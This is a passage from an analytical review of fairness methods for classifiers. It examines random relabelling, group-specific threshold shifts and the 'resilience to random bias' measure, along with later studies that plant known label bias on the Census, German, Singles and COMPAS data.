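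One earlier method, from *Discrimination aware decision tree learning* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2010), clearly outperformed random relabelling. It changed how a decision tree chooses its questions, and relabelled some of the tree's final decisions to reduce discrimination. Fish and colleagues list it at 16.0 percent error and 0.9 points of bias, making it 2 points more accurate than their boundary shift. They played this down by saying that the tree's bias had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and that the boundary shift's was at least ten times smaller. Their own results contradict this, since they report standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.1 points for the boundary shift on Census.

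The boundary shift may have performed worse because it moves only one threshold. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* cites a proof that the best rule under statistical parity always has group-specific thresholds, but the best rule may well move both. Near the threshold a classifier is right only about half the time, so accepting the few women just below it or rejecting the few men just above it loses almost no accuracy. The loss grows as each threshold moves further. Moving both thresholds therefore gives a lower error than moving only the women's, though some men then lose the positive outcome. Working with finished yes-or-no decisions is even more restrictive. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) notes that flipping labels alone may not reach the best attainable combination of error rates.

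Group thresholds have since become a standard tool, and some versions also use random choice. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested the threshold optimizer in Fairlearn, a software package for fair machine learning, and got different results from otherwise identical runs because the optimizer chose at random between thresholds and the random seed for that choice had not been fixed.

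### The two smaller datasets

Random relabelling had its best result on the German data. With AdaBoost, it had an error of 24.3 percent, compared with 27.5 percent for the boundary shift and 27.6 percent for an earlier massaging method by Kamiran and Calders. However, it left 3.8 points of bias, compared with 0.3 for the boundary shift and 3.3 for the massaging method. With logistic regression, random relabelling was better than the massaging method on both scores, with 26.6 percent error and 1.0 point of bias.

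These rankings are unreliable because the dataset is small, and the formula for the accuracy lost to relabelling suggests that AdaBoost's result is a fluke. The published percentages imply that about a sixth of the applicants were under 25, so closing AdaBoost's gap means changing the decisions of roughly 40 people in every 1,000. For random relabelling to be 3 percentage points more accurate than the boundary shift, the share of good risks among the people it accepted would have to be some 40 percentage points higher. That would mean AdaBoost ranked those applicants far worse than guessing would. An unlucky split of the data is a more plausible explanation, especially as the test used only part of the 1,000 records.

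The reported standard deviations are also large. The unmodified AdaBoost had a bias of 26 points with a standard deviation of 27, and logistic regression with the boundary shift had a bias of 1.4 points with a standard deviation of 22. These deviations may still understate the uncertainty. For the unmodified SVM, the standard deviation of the error over ten runs was zero on all three datasets, apart from rounding error. This would be very unlikely if each run had used a new test sample, so at least some of the averages probably come from a single split. On the same data, *Be Intentional About Fairness!* later found that an average of 12 percent of predictions flipped among models within 2 points of each other.

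Fish and colleagues considered the German data too small to support a significant conclusion and kept them mainly for comparison with earlier work. The boundary shift relies on differences in confidence, but the SVM with a Gaussian kernel, which allows curved boundaries, overfitted and gave almost everyone the same confidence. They switched to a linear SVM for this dataset.

On Singles, random relabelling left biases of 14.6, 30.3 and 21.2 points, each at least twice the bias of the unmodified learner. The method should bring the expected gap to zero on any dataset, and the standard deviations of 1 to 4 points are far too small to explain the difference. Fish and colleagues do not discuss this result. The relabelling may have promoted far too many people or people in the wrong group, but the biases are reported without signs, so it is impossible to tell which. An error in the program seems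 more likely than a weakness of the method, but either way the Singles results do not support the claim that random relabelling scores well.

The Singles results have a second problem. Fish and colleagues single out the boundary shift with logistic regression as the best method on Singles, but its error, bias and resilience to random bias (the paper's third measure) all match those of the boundary shift with AdaBoost on the German data to four decimal places. Someone probably copied a column into the wrong table. The Singles entry is more likely to be the mistake, because the resilience value fits the other German results and is more than double any other on Singles. Without that entry, the boundary shift still has lower error and much lower bias than random relabelling for both remaining learners.

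### Whom each method promoted

The best remaining evidence is the Census data, but the comparison on it was not entirely new. Kamiran and Calders had already compared random flips with separate thresholds for each group on the same dataset, using a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and a naive Bayes classifier. Thresholds did considerably better with all three. Kamiran and Calders set both approaches aside because each uses a person's sex when making a decision, which they wanted to avoid for legal reasons.

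They also derived what the best random flips should cost. If the base model has accuracy $\text{acc}$, the smaller group is a share $s$ of the population, and the flips reduce the gap by $g$, the expected loss of accuracy is

$$(2\,\text{acc} - 1)\, s\, g.$$

For the logistic regression of Fish and colleagues, with $\text{acc} = 0.852$, $s = 0.33$ and $g = 0.197$, the formula gives a loss of 4.6 points, while the observed loss was 6.0. The formula assumes that a flipped decision had the same 14.8 percent chance of being wrong as any other. But few women in the data had high incomes, and according to the records, most of the rejected women had been rejected correctly.

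The formula from the previous section, in which the added error is $s(a-b)(1-2q)$, makes it possible to work out how many were not. Closing the gap meant changing the decisions of $0.33 \times 0.197$, or 6.5 percent, of all people. The coin raised the error from 14.8 to 20.8 percent, so

$$0.060 \approx 0.065\,(1-2q), \qquad q \approx 0.04.$$

The boundary shift raised the error to 18.0 percent, which gives $q^* \approx 0.25$. About 4 percent of the women whom the coin promoted therefore had high-income labels, compared with about 25 percent of those whom the boundary shift promoted. The same calculation gives about 5 and 26 percent for AdaBoost, and about 2 and 14 percent for the SVM, whose confidences apparently predicted less well which rejected women had high incomes. These are rough estimates. For logistic regression, the coin's error had a standard deviation of 0.4 points across runs,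 which corresponds to 3 percentage points in $q$.

In a population of 1,000, applying either method to logistic regression would change the prediction for about 65 women from low income to high income. Around 3 of the women whose predictions were changed by random relabelling would have high incomes on record, compared with around 16 of those changed by the boundary shift.

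## Resilience to random bias, the measure proposed in 2016

The estimate that random relabelling promotes 3 high-earning women and a boundary shift 16 depends on the recorded labels, which Fish and colleagues did not trust. They had no unbiased labels to check against, so they proposed corrupting the labels on purpose. A researcher who adds a bias knows which labels are wrong and can count how many of the wronged people a method accepts. They called the measure based on this idea *resilience to random bias* (RRB).

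### How the test works

The test has four steps:

1. Toss a fair coin for each person in the dataset and record the result as a new feature $Z$. The feature has no connection with the label or with anything else in the data. The people with $Z=0$ become the protected group.
2. Change each positive label in that group to negative with probability $\eta$. Leave all other labels alone.
3. Train the method on the altered data, including the new feature.
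4. Take the members of the group whose original label was positive, and find the share whom the trained classifier accepts.

With $Y$ for the original label and $\hat{Y}$ for the decision after training on corrupted labels, the measure is

$$\text{RRB}_\eta = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=0,\ Y=1).$$

Fish and colleagues allowed any $\eta$ from zero up to, but not including, one half. They used 0.2 in their experiments and averaged ten runs.

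In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 past applicants, and coin flips put 500 of them in the protected group. Those 500 fall into five bands of 100 people according to their chance of being a good risk, and the other 500 fall into the same bands.

| Chance of being a good risk | Good risks in the protected group | Still recorded as good after the flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 72 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 56 |
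| 0.6 | 60 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8 |

A classifier that learns these frequencies perfectly accepts every band in which more than half the records are good. Outside the protected group, it accepts the top three bands, or 300 people. Inside the group, the share of good records in the third band has dropped to 48 percent, so the classifier accepts only 200 people. They include 160 of the 250 good risks, which gives an RRB of 0.64.

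To restore parity, the lender must accept 100 more members of the group. A boundary shift accepts the third band. Random relabelling gives each of the 300 rejected applicants a one-in-three chance. If $r$ is the share of good risks already accepted and $p$ the flip probability, random relabelling raises RRB on average to

$$r + p(1-r),$$

which here is $0.64 + 0.12 = 0.76$. The table adds two other classifiers for comparison: one that never sees the new feature and one that accepts everybody.

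| | Accepted | Good risks accepted | RRB | Bad risks accepted | Error on the original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 200 | 160 | 0.64 | 40 | 26% |
| Random relabelling | 300 | 190 | 0.76 | 110 | 34% |
| Boundary shift | 300 | 220 | 0.88 | 80 | 22% |
| New feature hidden | 300 | 220 | 0.88 | 80 | 22% |
| Everybody accepted | 500 | 250 | 1.00 | 250 | 50% |

Fish and colleagues regard random flips as a comparatively mild form of bias. They argue that if a method cannot recover from random flips, there is little reason to think it can cope with other kinds of bias. They therefore present RRB as a "minimally necessary condition" for treating individuals fairly, but not necessarily a sufficient one. They leave its relation to other definitions of individual fairness for later work.

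### Results

These are the RRB scores for the datasets and methods of the previous section:

| | Unmodified | Random relabelling | Random massaging | Boundary shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, SVM | 0.270 | 0.282 or 0.293 | 0.255 | 0.317 |
| Census, logistic regression | 0.465 | 0.470 | 0.428 | 0.540 |
| Census, AdaBoost | 0.437 | 0.466 | 0.441 | 0.546 |
| German, SVM | 0.676 | 0.783 | 0.623 | 0.862 |
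| German, logistic regression | 0.307 | 0.856 | 0.674 | 0.869 |
| German, AdaBoost | 0.677 | 0.863 | 0.697 | 0.860 |
| Singles, SVM | 0.242 | 0.259 | 0.255 | 0.306 |
| Singles, logistic regression | 0.197 | 0.321 | 0.212 | 0.860 (probably an error) |
| Singles, AdaBoost | 0.286 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.403 |

On the Census data, the boundary shift beat random relabelling by 7 points with logistic regression and by 8 with AdaBoost. Both leads are several times the standard deviations across runs, which were 1 to 2 points. With the SVM, the lead was 2 to 4 points, depending on which of two published values is right. The shift's standard deviation there was 2.5 points.

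Fish and colleagues conclude that RRB distinguishes a naive method from the boundary shift when the two perform comparably. The German data are the best test of this claim, because random relabelling matched the shift there on error and bias. With logistic regression, the two methods were within half a point of each other on both measures, and their RRB scores were 0.856 and 0.869, with standard deviations above 0.04. With AdaBoost, random relabelling had a slightly higher RRB score than the shift. AdaBoost on the Singles data gave another near-tie, at 0.400 and 0.403. RRB clearly separated the methods on the Census data, but error already ranked them correctly there. On the German data, where error and bias were similar, RRB mostly failed to separate them, except with the SVM, where the shift led by 8 points.

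The small size of the German sample is part of the reason. Kun's documentation for the program, *Code and experiments for "A confidence-based approach for balancing fairness and accuracy"* (j2kun, 2016), shows a trial run on these data with an error of 0.258258…, which is consistent with 86 mistakes among 333 test subjects. If the RRB scores came from a test set of that size, each run had only about 117 good risks in the artificial group, and AdaBoost's difference of 0.003 amounts to less than half a person.

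The other reason is that most of the German applicants are good risks. Planting the bias changes about 14 percent of the labels in the artificial group, compared with 5 percent on the Census data, so it opens a wider gap and leaves fewer rejected people from whom to close it. Solving $r + p(1-r) = 0.863$ for $p$ with $r = 0.677$ suggests that random relabelling accepted about 57 percent of the people AdaBoost had rejected. At that rate, it accepts most of the good risks regardless of their scores. For AdaBoost on the Census data, the same calculation gives about 5 percent.

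### Mistakes in the published scores

Fish and colleagues reported the RRB scores twice, once in a summary and once beside the errors and biases, and two of the Census values differ. Random relabelling with the SVM is listed as both 0.2821 and 0.2926. Fair weak learning, the variant of AdaBoost whose crude rules are chosen to balance error against bias, is listed as both 0.5174 and 0.4321. The second discrepancy matters more because unmodified AdaBoost scored 0.4372, so fair weak learning recovers more of the wronged people than unmodified AdaBoost if the higher value is correct, but not if the lower one is.

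The Singles entry for the boundary shift with logistic regression duplicates a German entry, including the standard deviation of RRB (0.067). The standard deviation of the bias is 0.640 in one table and 0.064 in the other, which looks like a typing error. The true RRB for this method on Singles is therefore unknown.

Unmodified logistic regression also has a suspiciously low score on the German data, 0.307, while the other two learners scored 0.68. If its true score was also about 0.68, random relabelling would have needed a flip probability of about 55 percent to reach 0.856, close to the 57 percent for AdaBoost. Starting from 0.307, it would have needed 79 percent. The apparent rise from 0.307 to 0.869 under the boundary shift is therefore weak evidence for the shift.

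The results for random massaging are harder to explain. On the German data, the planted flips reduce the share of good labels in the artificial group from 70 to 56 percent. To restore that share, massaging must turn about 32 percent of the group's negative labels positive. A classifier that learned the resulting frequencies would accept members of the group whose true chance of a good label was above 0.33, while requiring 0.5 from everyone else. Massaging should then have a higher RRB than the boundary shift, yet its scores were between 0.62 and 0.70, about the same as for an untreated SVM or AdaBoost. These scores would make sense if the program had massaged the labels of the real protected group, applicants under 25, instead of the artificial one. The article does not contain enough information to confirm this, but anyone could check with the published code, which includes a script that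 reruns every experiment.

### What raises the score

RRB is a true positive rate, so it does not count the bad risks that a method accepts. A lender who approves everybody gets a perfect 1. Fish and colleagues meant RRB to be read together with bias and accuracy. On the Census data, accuracy would reveal the problem, because this lender's error would be 76 percent. It would not do so on the German data, where accepting everybody gives 30.1 percent error, no bias and an RRB of 1. The SVM with the boundary shift had 29.8 percent error, 2.7 points of bias and an RRB of 0.862. Accepting everybody therefore gives better bias and RRB than the SVM, with only 0.3 points more error.

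Random relabelling benefits from the same weakness. It only turns rejections into acceptances, so its expected RRB cannot be lower than that of the classifier it starts from, and in the experiments it was higher in all nine cases. In the invented example, it raises RRB from 0.64 to 0.76, which would suggest that the lender had become fairer to individuals, even though the error on the original labels rises from 26 to 34 percent.

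The relation between RRB and error has a simple form. Let $m$ be the share of good risks in the artificial group, $v$ the share of the group whom the method accepts, and $r$ its RRB. Then the group's error on the original labels is

$$m + v - 2mr.$$

If two methods accept the same number of people, the one with the higher RRB has the lower error. RRB then gives the same information as accuracy on the uncorrupted labels, but the differences between methods appear larger. On the Census data, the boundary shift's 7-point lead in RRB with logistic regression would correspond to 3.4 points of accuracy inside the group, or half that over the whole dataset. RRB's advantage over the usual accuracy score comes from checking against uncorrupted labels, which any measure of error could use. When two methods accept different numbers of people, RRB favours the one that accepts more, whether or not its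 decisions are accurate.

A low score does not prove unfairness either. Suppose the lender in the example would lose money on anyone with less than an 82 percent chance of repaying, so it accepts only the top band. Even if it undid the planted bias completely and treated both halves alike, it would accept 90 of 250 good risks, an RRB of 0.36. Fish and colleagues call the condition necessary but give no threshold, and no single threshold could work for both this lender and the German data.

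The natural comparison is with the same method's true positive rate on uncorrupted labels. Fish and colleagues did not report that rate, but their Census results put a lower limit on it for the SVM. About 23.9 percent of people had high incomes, and the unmodified SVM misclassified about 14.7 percent of all people. Even if every error was a rejected high earner, the SVM rejected at most about 61 percent of high earners, so its true positive rate was at least 38 percent. After the planted bias, the rate was 27 percent. This supports Fish and colleagues' remark that the SVM seemed to overfit the random flips.

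### Why the test suits the boundary shift

The planted bias has a shape that a boundary shift can reverse exactly. Suppose the classifier's scores are *calibrated*, meaning that among people with a score of 0.7, 70 percent have a positive label. A member of the artificial group whose true chance is $\pi$ has a recorded chance of $(1-\eta)\pi$. The classifier accepts people with a recorded chance above 0.5, which in the group means

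$$\pi > \frac{0.5}{1-\eta}.$$

The effective threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625 when $\eta = 0.2$, to 0.83 when $\eta = 0.4$, and to 1 when $\eta = 0.5$, where the classifier would reject the whole group. But the flips multiply every group member's chance of a positive label by the same factor, so they don't change the order of the applicants within the group. When $\eta = 0.2$, lowering the group's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 therefore accepts exactly the people whom an unbiased classifier would have accepted.

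The method also uses parity to determine how far to move the threshold. Equal acceptance rates are correct here because the coin that created the two halves made them alike in every respect. Equal opportunity would lead to the same threshold. Since the flips hit good risks at random, those still recorded as good are a representative sample of all the good risks, and equalising true positive rates on the corrupted records equalises them on the originals too. Real groups may differ in ways unrelated to incorrect records, and then neither criterion is certain to give the right threshold.

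Hiding the new feature works almost as well. A classifier trained without $Z$ learns from both halves together, where the average chance of a positive label is $(1-\eta/2)\pi$, so its effective threshold is 0.556 for everyone. Its RRB score is close to its ordinary true positive rate, even without any fairness method. A learner that had access to $Z$ but did not use it would get the same result. With real data, hiding the protected attribute rarely helps much, because other columns contain information about the group. No other column contains information about $Z$, so hiding it is effective. RRB therefore gives a high score to a remedy that does little in practice, and it cannot detect a method that discriminates through columns related to the protected attribute.

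A different pattern of bias can reverse the ranking. Suppose the lender's loan officers treat strong and weak applicants correctly but use their discretion against those in the middle. In the third band, where 60 of 100 protected applicants are good risks, they record 50 of those 60 as bad. The number of wrong labels is the same as before, but the band now looks like the weakest, with a recorded chance of 0.1 of being a good risk. The unmodified classifier still accepts the top two bands. To restore parity, the boundary shift now accepts the fourth band, where only 20 of 100 are good risks, and its RRB is 0.72. Random relabelling still averages 0.76 because it does not depend on the corrupted scores. It also has a lower error on the original labels, 34 percent compared with 38 percent for the boundary shift.

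This pattern is arguably more realistic than a uniform rate of flips. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) produce a similar pattern by subtracting a penalty from an underlying score, such as an exam grade, before they set the pass mark. Apart from some added noise, only people who would have narrowly passed lose their positive label. Fish and colleagues accepted that real bias may not be random and suggested adapting their measure to models of bias from social science.

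### Later use and a better version

Few researchers have used RRB since 2016. Hort and colleagues counted 109 fairness metrics in 324 publications with experiments. Their table of popular metrics omits RRB, although it includes one with a single user. The idea of planting a bias has been more successful than the measure itself.

The closest successor is a measure simply called resilience. Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2019), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, credit Fish and colleagues with the first random swaps of labels in fair machine learning. They also write that the earlier study assumed no access to the protected attribute, which does not match its definition, since the classifier there receives the new feature. Their own measure divides one loss by another:

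$$\text{resilience} = \frac{\text{loss of a standard learner trained on clean labels}}{\text{loss of the method trained on biased labels}}.$$

Both losses are measured on clean labels, so wrongful acceptances count against a method. The ratio also provides the missing reference point, because a method that recovers completely scores 1 however hard the task is. With error as the loss, random relabelling now ranks below the unmodified classifier on the protected half of the invented example, scoring 0.65 against 0.85. The boundary shift scores $22/22 = 1$, and accepting everybody scores 0.44.

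A single ratio still does not show which mistakes a method makes, so RRB remains useful as one number among several. A researcher could also report the false positive rate and the acceptance rate in the artificial group, along with all three figures for the same method trained on clean labels. In the example, the false positive rate is 44 percent for random relabelling, 32 percent for the boundary shift and 16 percent for the unmodified classifier. The boundary shift's rate is the same as the rate in the other half, which shows that the extra acceptances restore equal treatment.

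The strength and shape of the planted bias should vary too. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) already tests other fairness scores over a range of bias strengths. Some of the planted features should correlate with group membership, to catch methods that only hide a column. Some of the artificial groups should also differ in their true rates, which would catch methods that assume parity.

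RRB still treats a dataset's original labels as the truth, even though people apply fairness methods to the Census or German data because those labels may already be biased. If past loan officers recorded a creditworthy woman as a bad risk, accepting her does not raise a method's RRB, and lowers it if false positives are counted. Legast and colleagues avoid much of this problem by adding bias to real datasets that show little discrimination to begin with.

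## Later tests that plant a known bias in the training data

Later researchers also corrupt labels on purpose, as in resilience to random bias, but they change most of the other details. They take a dataset whose labels they treat as true, corrupt the training part by a known rule, train each method on the corrupted records and score it on clean ones. They usually plant the bias against a real group, such as women in the Adult data, and report ordinary measures of accuracy and fairness instead of a single true positive rate.

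Scoring on clean labels can reverse a ranking. In the previous section's example of 500 protected applicants, the planted flips cut the share of good labels in the third band from 60 to 48 percent, so the unmodified classifier rejected that band. These are the errors each method makes among the 500, counted against both sets of labels:

| | Errors on corrupted labels | Errors on original labels |
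|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 144 | 130 |
| Boundary shift | 148 | 110 |
| Random relabelling (average) | 196 | 170 |

Accepting more people lowers the error only if more than half of the additional people are good risks. This is true of the third band under the original labels but not under the corrupted ones, so boundary shift improves on doing nothing when judged by the original labels but looks slightly worse when judged by the corrupted ones. Random relabelling raises the error under both sets of labels, because only 30 percent of the additional people it accepts are good risks.

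### When a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) work out when a fairness constraint can completely undo a planted bias. They assume that the best possible classifier accepts the same share of both groups, and that true labels disagree with it at random, with the same probability $\varepsilon$ for everybody. They corrupt the protected group's records in two ways. Labelling bias turns each good label into a bad one with probability $\eta$, as in the 2016 test. Under-representation bias keeps each good risk in the data with probability $\beta_+$ and each bad risk with probability $\beta_-$.

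Ordinary training can fail badly on such data. With labelling bias alone, a fraction $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\eta)$ of the protected people whom the best classifier would accept have good labels. If $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.5$, that fraction is 40 percent, so a program that minimises error on the records rejects the whole protected group.

Requiring equal opportunity can prevent this. The corruption hits good risks regardless of their features, so the best classifier still has equal true positive rates on the corrupted data. A program that rejected the whole protected group would have a true positive rate of zero there. It would then have to reject every good risk outside the group too, and the intact records of that group would count those rejections as errors. The proof comes down to comparing the best classifier with accepting everybody and rejecting everybody. If the protected group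 is a share $s$ of the population, the best classifier has the lowest error under the constraint when

$$(1-s)(1-2\varepsilon) + s\,[(1-\varepsilon)\beta_+(1-2\eta) - \varepsilon\beta_-] > 0$$

and

$$(1-s)(1-2\varepsilon) + s\,[(1-\varepsilon)\beta_- - \varepsilon\beta_+(1-2\eta)] > 0.$$

The first inequality rules out rejecting everybody and the second rules out accepting everybody. In the example above, with $s = 0.3$ and nobody removed, the left sides are 0.36 and 0.66. Equal opportunity therefore recovers the best classifier from data that would otherwise lead to rejecting the whole group. If the group is at most a third of the population and $\varepsilon$ is below one quarter, both inequalities hold however strong the planted bias is. But with $s = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\eta = 0.9$, the first left side is $-0.23$, so the constrained program rejects everybody in both groups.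 The result also assumes unlimited data.

Under labelling bias, equalized odds rules out even a perfect classifier. Suppose each group has 100 good and 100 bad risks, and the planted bias labels 20 of the protected group's good risks as bad. In the unprotected group, the perfect classifier has a true positive rate of 100 percent and a false positive rate of zero. In the protected group, it accepts 20 of the 120 people labelled bad, an apparent false positive rate of 17 percent. It could lower that rate only by rejecting good risks, because the mislabelled ones look like the rest.

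Statistical parity can rule out the perfect classifier when people are missing from the data. If half of the protected good risks disappear, the perfect classifier accepts a third of the protected people who remain and half of everyone else, which violates parity. Blum and Stangl write that parity has similar limitations under labelling bias, but their definitions do not support this. Flipping a label does not change anyone's features, so in the example with 20 wrong labels the perfect classifier still accepts half of each group, as parity requires. Liao and Naghizadeh's later analysis, described below, is more reliable on this point.

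Blum and Stangl also consider *reweighting*, which counts some training records more heavily than others. In the same example, the protected group has 80 good labels and 120 bad ones, so counting each good label one and a half times restores the even split found in the other group. This works against either bias alone, but together the two can offset each other in the share of good labels. Suppose 100 of 400 protected people are good risks, and the biases remove 200 of the bad risks and mislabel 50 of the good ones. A quarter of the remaining 200 people have good labels, the same share as in the original 400, so reweighting changes nothing. Yet the good risks now have 50 good labels and 50 bad ones, so accepting them all produces the same error on the training data as rejecting them all.

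### Accuracy and fairness on clean labels

In *Unlocking Fairness*, also published in 2019, Wick, Panda and Tristan complained that researchers cite label bias as a reason to build fair methods but ignore it when evaluating those methods. They took the idea of simulating biased data from Fish and colleagues, and scored the same classifiers on both the biased and the unbiased labels. Some of their data were entirely artificial, and the rest came from COMPAS, records on defendants in a Florida county that show who was rearrested within two years. They treated the rearrest labels as unbiased and generated biased versions of them.

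The fairer classifiers sometimes lost accuracy on the biased labels, which is the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but on the unbiased labels they were more accurate than a standard classifier. Their lead grew with the amount of planted bias. This gain does not follow from the definition of fairness because, as Wick and colleagues point out, a perfectly random classifier is also fair by their measure, the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates.

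The main COMPAS result depends on the assumption that both groups really have the same rate of positive labels. People were removed from the data to make the rates equal. When the real difference was left in place, enforcing parity reduced accuracy, even on the unbiased labels, until the planted bias was large enough. Parity therefore improves accuracy when the planted bias accounts for most of the difference between groups, but someone with only biased records cannot easily tell whether it does.

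Wick and colleagues then held label bias at 20 percent and made positive examples from the protected group increasingly rare in the training data. Two fairness methods that relied on the training data overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. A third method, which penalised differences between the groups' average predicted probabilities on a separate set of unlabelled people, kept its ratio of acceptance rates close to one. However, that set was free of selection bias in the simulation, which a real lender could not assume of its own data.

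Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the person who assigns the labels tries to be accurate but is prejudiced, so the biased labels are as close as possible to the true ones, given a certain amount of bias. When the bias is a violation of parity, this assumption implies that prejudice multiplies the odds of a good label by a constant for each group. Suppose the constant for the protected group is one half. An applicant with a 60 percent chance of being a good risk has odds of 3 to 2, which prejudice reduces to 3 to 4, or a 43 percent chance of a good label. Counting this group's good labels twice as heavily as its bad ones restores the original odds.

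Jiang and Nachum prove that training on suitably weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of people. Since nobody knows the right weights, their program searches for them by repeatedly training a classifier, measuring the remaining bias and adjusting the weights.

They tested this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They changed the labels of a fifth of the training images to "2" and scored each method on the true labels:

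| | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true labels | 97.85% |
| No correction | 88.18% |
| Adjusting the trained classifier's outputs | 89.79% |
| Fairness penalty during training | 94.05% |
| Reweighting | 96.16% |

Reweighting recovered most of the lost accuracy, helped by Jiang and Nachum telling the program that a tenth of its predictions should be "2", the rate in the true labels. On the Adult data, where they planted no bias and scored predictions against the recorded labels, reweighting for parity raised the error from 14.15 to 16.51 percent. Whether this increase is a real loss of accuracy depends on how biased the census labels are, which cannot be determined from the Adult data.

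### Changing the kind of corruption

A method that recovers from one kind of corruption may fail on another. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, studied a lender who chooses a threshold for each group so as to satisfy a fairness criterion on corrupted data. They asked whether the same thresholds would still satisfy the criterion on clean data:

| Corruption | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity | Equal false positive rates |
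|---|---|---|---|
| Good risks in the protected group labelled bad | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Bad risks outside the group labelled good | Holds | Fails in general | Holds |
| Protected group's features understated | Fails in general | Fails in general | Fails in general |

Each criterion still works if the corruption doesn't change the statistics it depends on. Randomly labelling good risks as bad doesn't change the true positive rates, but it adds good risks to the people labelled bad, which distorts the false positive rate. Equalized odds needs both rates, so it is vulnerable to both kinds of labelling error. Understated features are harder to deal with, although equal opportunity still works if they affect only bad risks, and equal false positive rates still work if they affect only good ones.

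A lender can satisfy a fairness criterion on clean data and still make worse decisions because its training data was corrupted. When good risks in the protected group are mislabelled as bad, the lender becomes stricter with that group. To satisfy parity or equal opportunity, it must then become stricter with the other group too. The gap on clean data is still zero, but the lender rejects people in both groups whom it would have accepted without the corruption. A planted-bias test that reported only the gap would not reveal these extra rejections.

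This result seems to contradict Blum and Stangl's proof that equal opportunity can recover the best classifier exactly, but the two papers make different assumptions about applicants near the threshold. In Blum and Stangl's model, everyone whom the best classifier accepts is equally likely to be a good risk, so the threshold doesn't move unless the bias is strong enough to make rejecting everybody look better. In Liao and Naghizadeh's model, the chance of repayment rises gradually with the score, so even a small bias moves the threshold. Real credit scores look more like the gradual model, so equal opportunity probably won't recover the best classifier exactly in practice.

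They also ran the test on the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used. They took the repayment rates as the truth and lowered the rates for black borrowers. Without a fairness constraint, the most profitable policy on the corrupted data excluded all black applicants, even at fairly low levels of bias. Every constraint they tried prevented this. On the Adult and German data, constrained classifiers trained on corrupted labels were sometimes more accurate than unconstrained ones.

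*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* varied the strength of the corruption more systematically, with 110 settings for each dataset. A hundred of them removed different shares of good and bad risks from the protected group, and ten flipped between 0 and 90 percent of its good labels. Many fair classifiers became less accurate and less fair as the bias grew, and plain logistic regression was often fairer than they were. Three methods stayed stable: simple reweighting, Jiang and Nachum's version of it, and exponentiated gradient, which trains a series of classifiers on weighted data and makes partly random decisions. But stability is of limited value on its own, since a lender who rejects everybody also has the same error and a gap of zero in all 110 settings.

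In 2021, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues also planted a bias in images, in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*. They used handwritten digits, treating even digits as "eligible" and a blue background as the mark of the protected group. They trained about 3,000 models and tested them on balanced data. The more closely background colour predicted eligibility during training, the more biased the models became, including those designed to prevent bias, even though Reddy and colleagues reported the best result on each measure across all the tuning choices they tried. An advantage of this design is that nobody disputes whether a digit is even, but it biases only which images appear in the training data and leaves their labels correct.

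*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) planted errors in the labels, which were outlines of objects in pictures. On a set of face photographs, three standard approaches (a fairness penalty, adversarial training and aligning the groups' features) brought little or no improvement. The study's automatic search for labelling errors reported the opposite type of error when it compared the model's outlines with clean ones instead of corrupted ones. An auditor without clean labels could therefore misjudge the direction of the bias.

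### Tests that corrupt something else

Some recent tests look similar but measure different things. Software engineers use *mutation testing* to check a set of tests by inserting small faults into a program and counting how many the tests catch. Some machine learning versions change the training labels, but *FairPipes* (Molinier, Temple and Perrouin, 2024) left the trained model alone and changed the protected attribute in the test data. It shuffled the attribute's values, introduced a new value, gave everyone the same value or evened out the distribution. Over 53,900 runs with seven learning algorithms, support vector machines were hardly affected, while decision trees and small neural networks were affected most. The test measures whether a finished model depends on one column. A classifier that ignored the column would pass, even if it had learned biased labels through other features.

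*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) picks out training labels likely to have influenced a particular person's result, flips them, retrains the model and checks whether the decision about that person changes. This can show a rejected applicant that the decision may have depended on biased records, but the paper does not compare fairness methods.

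*Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms* (Vargas and Delgadillo, June 2026) illustrates why the test labels must stay clean. Vargas and Delgadillo trained random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression on the Adult, German and COMPAS data and on records of online students. They flipped up to 40 percent of the labels, the protected attributes or both, without targeting either group. Accuracy fell on most datasets as label noise increased, while the gap in error rates between groups mostly stayed level or shrank.

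But Vargas and Delgadillo added the noise before splitting the data, so the test labels were noisy too. Suppose a classifier is right about 85 percent of people and the noise does not affect what it learns. After 40 percent of the test labels flip, its measured accuracy is

$$0.85 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.57.$$

The classifier appears to have lost 28 points of accuracy, though it is as good as before. Noise in the protected attribute has a similar effect on fairness scores because it mixes the two groups in the test data, which tends to shrink any gap between them. Vargas and Delgadillo warn that their fairness measure may indicate equity where none exists. Scoring the same models on clean labels and true group membership would show how much of the apparent fairness is real.

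### Datasets with two sets of labels

A few real datasets contain both a biased and a less biased label for each person, so researchers don't have to add the bias themselves. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used one such dataset, published by Lenders and Calders in 2023, which covers 856 school students. Its biased labels are people's predictions of how well the students would do, and its less biased labels are the students' actual results. Defrance and colleagues trained fairness methods on the predictions and evaluated them on the actual results. To their knowledge, theirs was the first benchmark to use a real dataset of this kind.

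Such data capture people's real mistakes, which may be concentrated on certain kinds of student rather than spread evenly over a group. But such datasets are rare and usually small. Even if all 856 students were in the test set, an accuracy of 70 percent would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, too large to separate methods that differ by a point or two. The students' actual results may also be biased, and Defrance and colleagues call them "unbiased" only as shorthand for "less biased".

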